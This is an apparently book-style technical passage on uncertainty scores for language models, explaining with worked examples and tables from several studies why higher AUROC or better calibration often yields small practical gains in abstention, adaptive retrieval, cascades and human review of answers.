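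A question to the user helps only if the user knows the answer. Customers know which order they want to cancel, but may not know whether the company's rules allow it after dispatch. For that, the agent should look up the rules or ask an employee. The agent's greatest uncertainty is also not always the best thing to ask about. If a customer has two orders for the same item, at the same price and with the same delivery date, it may hardly matter which one the agent cancels, and asking would only waste the customer's time.

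## Why a score with better metrics can save little

Replacing an uncertainty score with one that has a better AUROC or calibration error often saves less than expected, because the saving also depends on how often the model is wrong, what its errors cost and what the system does instead of answering.

### The most that any score can gain

A perfect score would let through every right answer and block every wrong one, for a utility of A, the model's accuracy. Always answering earns A − L(1 − A) and always abstaining earns 0, so the largest possible gain over the better of the two is the smaller of

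A and L(1 − A).

At 95% accuracy and L = 1, even a perfect score can gain at most 0.05 points per question. If one score achieves 40% of that possible gain and another achieves 60%, they differ by 0.01 points per question, or one right answer per hundred questions. At L = 9 the possible gain is 0.45 points, and scores achieving the same shares of it differ by 0.09. The possible gain stops rising at L = 19, where the threshold t equals the model's accuracy.

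*Know Before You Fetch* (Dong, Qin and Shah, 2026) proves a similar limit for systems that can look up documents before answering. Let r be the share of questions where retrieval turns a wrong answer into a right one, and h the share where it does the reverse. If retrieval is free, deciding question by question whether to retrieve can improve accuracy over the better of always and never retrieving by at most the smaller of r and h. When retrieval almost never does harm, a system therefore loses almost no accuracy by retrieving every time.

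A price changes this. If each retrieval costs d points and L = 0, the limit becomes the smaller of

r(1 − d) and h + d(1 − r),

because a perfect score also avoids paying for retrievals that don't help. With r = 0.34 and h = 0.04, the possible gain is 0.04 when retrieval is free and about 0.11 when it costs 0.1 points.

### Better ordering in the wrong place

In the ten-answer example, a threshold of 0.75 accepts five answers, four of them right. The table compares the original graded score with two variations. One reshuffles the confidences of the five rejected answers so that the three wrong ones get the highest of those values. The other lowers the confidence of the accepted wrong answer from 0.9 to 0.7.

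| Score | AUROC | U_t at t = 0.75 | U_t at t = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected answers reshuffled | 0.60 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Original | 0.83 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| One error moved below 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Going from the reshuffled score to the original raises the AUROC by 0.23 but changes no decisions at t = 0.75. Moving one error across the threshold raises the AUROC by only 0.08 but quadruples the utility. A user with t = 0.5 benefits only from the first change.

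AURC has a similar weakness when errors differ in cost, as they do in UtilityBench. Lei and colleagues prove that AURC and a utility-based metric can rank two systems in opposite orders.

Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, show what AUROC averages over when a company sends its least certain answers to a reviewer. For each share of answers reviewed, from none to all, one can record the share of all errors that the review finds. The average of these values is

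(1 − A)/2 + A × AUROC.

The AUROC gives as much weight to reviewing 80% of answers as to reviewing 5%, although few companies could afford to review 80%.

Gulati and Wunder compared two scores on mathematics problems. One is a form of P(True), the probability the model assigns to "YES" when it judges its own answer. The other comes from a probe trained on the model's activations during that judgement. The last column gives the most errors that any score could find by selecting 5% of the answers.

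| Model and problems | AUROC: "YES" | AUROC: probe | Errors found at 5% review: "YES" | Errors found at 5% review: probe | Most possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, GSM8K | 0.85 | 0.88 | 26% | 49% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 0.87 | 0.86 | 31% | 40% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 0.70 | 0.81 | 12% | 23% | 28% |
| Gemma 3 12B, MATH | 0.82 | 0.91 | 20% | 25% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 0.85 | 0.89 | 16% | 17% | 19% |
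| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 0.70 | 0.87 | 8% | 10% | 10% |

With Qwen on GSM8K, the probe has no advantage in AUROC, but reviewing the 66 answers it selects finds about ten more of the 107 errors. The probe improves AUROC most with Llama on MATH, but there it raises the share of errors found by only 2 percentage points. Half of Llama's answers are wrong, so reviewing 5% of them can find at most a tenth of the errors, and the probe is already near that limit because nearly every answer it selects is wrong.

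AUROC also understated an improvement in function calling. Ignoring the tokens that only format a call barely changed AUROC, but Ye and colleagues found that doing so increased the accuracy gained by rejecting a fixed share of calls in all ten sets of requests.

### Deciding whether to look up documents

Adaptive retrieval is the best-studied case of using an uncertainty score to make a decision other than whether to abstain. The system typically answers from memory first. If the score shows high uncertainty, it looks up documents and answers again. Each lookup takes time, and irrelevant documents can make a correct answer wrong.

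Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?*, compared 27 uncertainty scores and eight published retrieval pipelines. They used Llama 3.1 8B, a keyword search of Wikipedia and 500 questions from each of six question sets. Questions in the last three sets in the table need facts from several documents. The accuracy of a perfect choice between retrieving once and not at all comes from *LLM-Independent Adaptive RAG*, a follow-up by Marina, Ivanov and colleagues (2025) with the same model and questions. The AUROC column covers the five scores that the first study analysed most closely.

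| Question set | AUROC | Never retrieve | Always retrieve | Best of 27 scores | Share retrieved by the best | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.60–0.63 | 44.6% | 49.6% | 51.2% | 58–81% | 60.8% |
| SQuAD | 0.57–0.74 | 17.6% | 31.2% | 31.8% | 96–98% | 36.0% |
| TriviaQA | 0.71–0.74 | 63.6% | 61.0% | 66.2% | 28% | 73.6% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 0.62–0.68 | 31.8% | 37.4% | 38.4% | 93–98% | 50.0% |
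| HotpotQA | 0.67–0.70 | 28.6% | 41.0% | 41.4% | 93–99% | 46.0% |
| MuSiQue | 0.59–0.67 | 10.6% | 10.0% | 10.4% | 97–99% | 16.4% |

A perfect choice would beat the better fixed policy by 5 to 13 points. The best of the 27 scores gained at most 2.6 points, even though it was chosen separately for each set after the results were known. The sampling error on most of these accuracies is about 2 points.

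On four of the six sets, the winning scores retrieved for more than 90% of the questions, so they saved few lookups. A higher AUROC can make little difference in that situation. On SQuAD, average token entropy had an AUROC of 0.74 and a score based on agreement between sampled answers had 0.57, but both led to an accuracy of 31.4%, with retrieval for 95% and 100% of questions respectively. Retrieval helps so often on SQuAD that even a good score gives little reason to skip it.

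The scores' accuracy and AUROC rankings agree only in part. Moskvoretskii and colleagues averaged each metric over the six sets and found a rank correlation of 0.65 across the 27 scores. When they instead normalized the metrics within each set, the correlation was −0.02. Averaging over sets removes some of the noise, which may explain part of the difference. The two scores with the highest accuracy both measure agreement between sampled answers, while scores based on token probabilities had the highest AUROC.

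The disagreement is clearer in the published pipelines. SeaKR retrieves when the model's internal states suggest uncertainty. DRAGIN retrieves when the model writes an improbable word, and rewrites the search query each time. IRCoT has no uncertainty score and keeps searching as it reasons until it reaches an answer. "Lookups" and "model calls" are averages per question.

| Method | TriviaQA: AUROC | Accuracy | Lookups | Model calls | 2Wiki: AUROC | Accuracy | Lookups | Model calls |
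|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average token entropy | 0.72 | 65.0% | 0.3 | 1.3 | 0.68 | 37.8% | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| SeaKR | 0.78 | 65.6% | 1.0 | 14.6 | 0.37 | 39.8% | 2.4 | 12.3 |
| DRAGIN | 0.52 | 66.6% | 2.1 | 4.1 | 0.46 | 45.6% | 2.9 | 5.8 |
| IRCoT | – | 60.8% | 2.7 | 2.7 | – | 45.4% | 4.4 | 4.4 |

DRAGIN has the highest accuracy on both sets, even though its AUROC is close to chance. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, its advantage probably comes from searching several times, since IRCoT does about as well without estimating uncertainty. On TriviaQA, average token entropy comes within 2 points of DRAGIN's accuracy with a seventh of the lookups and a third of the model calls, so it is the better choice for most users who pay for both.

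### The same score with a different fallback

Dong and colleagues kept the score fixed and changed the documents their system searched. For each question, it searched either a small pool of passages that usually contained the answer or 3.5 million Wikipedia passages. The system could read zero, one or five passages. They compared the confidence-based policy with the best policy that ignores confidence, such as always reading one passage or retrieving for a random half of the questions, under the same cap on the average number of passages.

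The table gives the effect of five passages, then the gain in accuracy over the best simple policy, all in percentage points. The model is Qwen3 with 8 or 32 billion parameters.

| Questions, documents, model | Rescued | Harmed | Gain, cap of ½ passage | Gain, cap of 2 | Gain at equal time, cap of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, pool, 8B | 33.7 | 3.7 | 7.5 | 1.1 | −3.0 |
| Natural Questions, pool, 8B | 44.3 | 2.1 | 5.4 | 0.2 | −3.3 |
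| MS MARCO, pool, 8B | 18.9 | 2.8 | 2.1 | 0.0 | −0.4 |
| TriviaQA, Wikipedia, 8B | 14.7 | 13.2 | 3.7 | 5.1 | 4.4 |
| Natural Questions, Wikipedia, 8B | 16.9 | 8.4 | 2.9 | 0.6 | −2.7 |
| TriviaQA, Wikipedia, 32B | 9.2 | 15.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Natural Questions, Wikipedia, 32B | 12.3 | 12.5 | 1.2 | 3.5 | 3.2 |

The two TriviaQA rows for the 8B model use the same answers from memory and the same confidences, so every metric of error detection is identical. With a cap of two passages, the score gains 1.1 points in one and 5.1 in the other. Pool passages harm few answers, so reading them every time is nearly optimal. Wikipedia passages harm almost as many as they rescue, which gives the score something to avoid. (The 3.5 points in the last row shrink to 0.6 if only exact matches count as correct.)

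With a cap of half a passage, the score helps in all seven settings, because the system has to ration lookups and confidence shows which questions need one. But confidence doesn't show how much to read. Among questions whose outcome changes with a first passage, low confidence separates those the passage corrects from those it makes wrong with an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.74. When the system goes from one passage to five, the AUROC is 0.44 to 0.58.

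A weak score also does little harm if the fallback is nearly always the right choice. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (She, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-32B on three sets of medical questions. On the two easier sets, confidence detected errors with AUROCs of 0.78 and 0.89, and retrieval changed accuracy by +2.4 and −1.4 points. On the hardest set, retrieval raised accuracy by 11.2 points, but the AUROC was 0.51.

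She and her colleagues conclude that confidence fails where it is needed most. But retrieval harmed the answers to only 13 of the 500 hardest questions, so even a perfect score could improve on always retrieving by at most 2.6 percentage points. It could also avoid few lookups, since the model answered only 15% of these questions correctly from memory. The stated confidence of five newer models also detected errors poorly on the hardest set. The best of them, Qwen3.7-Plus, fell from an AUROC of 0.87 on ordinary exam questions to 0.61. That comparison did not measure how much retrieval would have helped these models.

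Like more documents, more computation can be a fallback that improves few answers. Gulati and Wunder sent 10% of GSM8K problems back to the model for five new attempts and a majority vote, choosing the problems with either a probe or the probability of "YES". The probe had the better AUROC for both models, measured on a separate set of answers. For Llama, voting on every problem would correct 120 answers and make 28 correct ones wrong, and choosing problems with the probe gave 1.2 points more accuracy than choosing them with the probability of "YES". For Gemma, voting could correct only 19 of 1,319 answers, and the two scores led to the same accuracy.

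Even an AUROC for predicting which answers a larger model will correct doesn't determine the saving. Bouchard measured how well low confidence predicts these corrections, and the scores did best on MMLU and TriviaQA. But cascades that used average token entropy gained more on SimpleQA and LiveCodeBench, because the gain also depends on prices and on how many answers the larger model can correct.

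### Thresholds that don't carry over

Recalibration keeps the order of the scores, so its value depends on how the company sets its threshold. Dong and colleagues chose thresholds from labelled questions. For the 8B model on TriviaQA, recalibration reduced ECE from 0.33 to 0.06, but it changed no decisions there or in any other combination of setting and score they checked. If a company instead fixes the threshold in advance from its costs, recalibration can change its decisions.

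*Evaluating Confidence-Gated Retrieval with Matched Trajectory Replay* (Chhikara, 2026) tested such a fixed threshold. The system answers when confidence is at least 0.7 and otherwise retrieves, up to three times. If confidence is still too low, it gives no answer. Chhikara saved each model's answer and confidence at every step, then replayed the same records with raw and recalibrated confidence. For the answers saved before any retrieval, recalibration cut ECE from 26–44 percentage points to 2–2.5.

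Chhikara reports that recalibration raised the share of all questions answered correctly on HotpotQA but lowered it on MuSiQue. That share does not distinguish wrong answers from missing ones. A threshold of 0.7 implies an error penalty of about 2.3. At that penalty, the published rates give these utilities, before any deduction for retrieval.

| Questions and model | Raw confidence | Recalibrated | Always retrieve three times and answer |
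|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Mistral Small 4 | −0.93 | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-OSS-120B | 0.03 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-235B | −0.30 | 0.31 | 0.58 |
| MuSiQue, Mistral Small 4 | −1.80 | −0.06 | −0.50 |
| MuSiQue, GPT-OSS-120B | −0.61 | 0.12 | −0.28 |
| MuSiQue, Qwen3-235B | −0.84 | −0.23 | −0.32 |

In all six cases, the better ECE after recalibration did predict lower costs. On HotpotQA, however, always gathering all the evidence costs even less, unless lookups are expensive. On MuSiQue, two of the recalibrated systems cost more than abstaining every time.

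One reason is that Chhikara fitted a single correction for each model to questions from both HotpotQA and MuSiQue. Answers that passed the 0.7 threshold were right 80% to 89% of the time on HotpotQA, but on MuSiQue only 46% of Mistral's and 60% of Qwen's were right. Chhikara also fitted the correction to answers given before any retrieval, and after three retrievals it made ECE worse for all three models.

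Trained scores have the same problem. Gulati and Wunder's probe had a lower AUROC whenever they trained it on GSM8K and used it on MATH, or the reverse. In five of six cases it did worse than the untrained probability of "YES", though the two set-ups also differed in numerical precision and maximum answer length. In Moskvoretskii and colleagues' tests, moving a retrieval rule to another question set usually reduced accuracy by less than 4%, but the systems tended to retrieve more often, which protects accuracy but saves fewer lookups.

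Fitting a rule to very few labels can also remove the gain. When Dong and colleagues chose the confidence-based policy using 60 labelled questions, it did 0.9 to 1.8 points worse than the best simple policy in all three pool settings.

### The price of the score

As in a cascade, the system generates a first answer to every question. In Dong and colleagues' measurements on TriviaQA, the 8B model took 107 milliseconds to produce this answer, compared with 132 to 146 for retrieving one passage and answering from it. A system choosing between zero and one passage saves time only if it skips retrieval for at least 73% to 96% of questions, depending on the setting.

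The last column of their table includes this time. Four of the seven settings now show a loss, including all three with passage pools. Only the three settings where the system skips retrieval for at least 60% of questions still show a gain.

Scores based on sampling take more compute, as they do in cascades. Moskvoretskii and colleagues appear to leave the extra samples out of the model calls they report for these scores, since the reported calls equal one plus the number of lookups. *Uncertainty Quantification for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning* (2025) proposes a method that needs three generated responses, or about 700 tokens, for an average AUROC of 77%. Earlier methods needed ten responses and about 1,700 tokens to reach the same AUROC, so the new method would save money for a company that pays by the token.

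*Retrieval as a Decision* (2025) computes its score from only the first few tokens of a draft. Marina and colleagues predict the need for retrieval without calling the model, using features of the question such as its type and how often people view the Wikipedia pages of the things it mentions. On TriviaQA, question type alone gave an accuracy of 64.0% with lookups for 29% of questions, about the same as the sampling-based agreement score. On Natural Questions, the best of these features gave an accuracy of 49.8%, barely above always retrieving, with lookups still needed for over 90% of questions.

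### Where confidence did save lookups

A confidence score works well for deciding when to retrieve if retrieval helps on many questions, the model can answer the rest without it, and the score separates the two groups. In *Know When You're Wrong*, a 2026 paper on error detection, retrieval raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on TriviaQA from 54% to 73%. A version fine-tuned for calibration gained 18.75 of a possible 19.75 points while retrieving for 58% of questions. Retrieving for a random 58% would have gained about 11.5 points.

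Before building a score, a company can estimate the possible gain by running a few hundred labelled questions with and without documents and counting the rescued and harmed answers. Choosing the final policy from such a sample is harder. Dong and colleagues simulated pilots of 400 questions, using each to pick the fastest policy within one point of the best fixed policy's accuracy. With TriviaQA and Natural Questions pools, the pilots nearly always led to the same choice as the full data. For the 8B model on TriviaQA with Wikipedia, where several policies were almost equally good, 56% of the pilots led to a policy that missed the accuracy target. Requiring stronger statistical evidence before accepting a faster policy reduced that to 10%.
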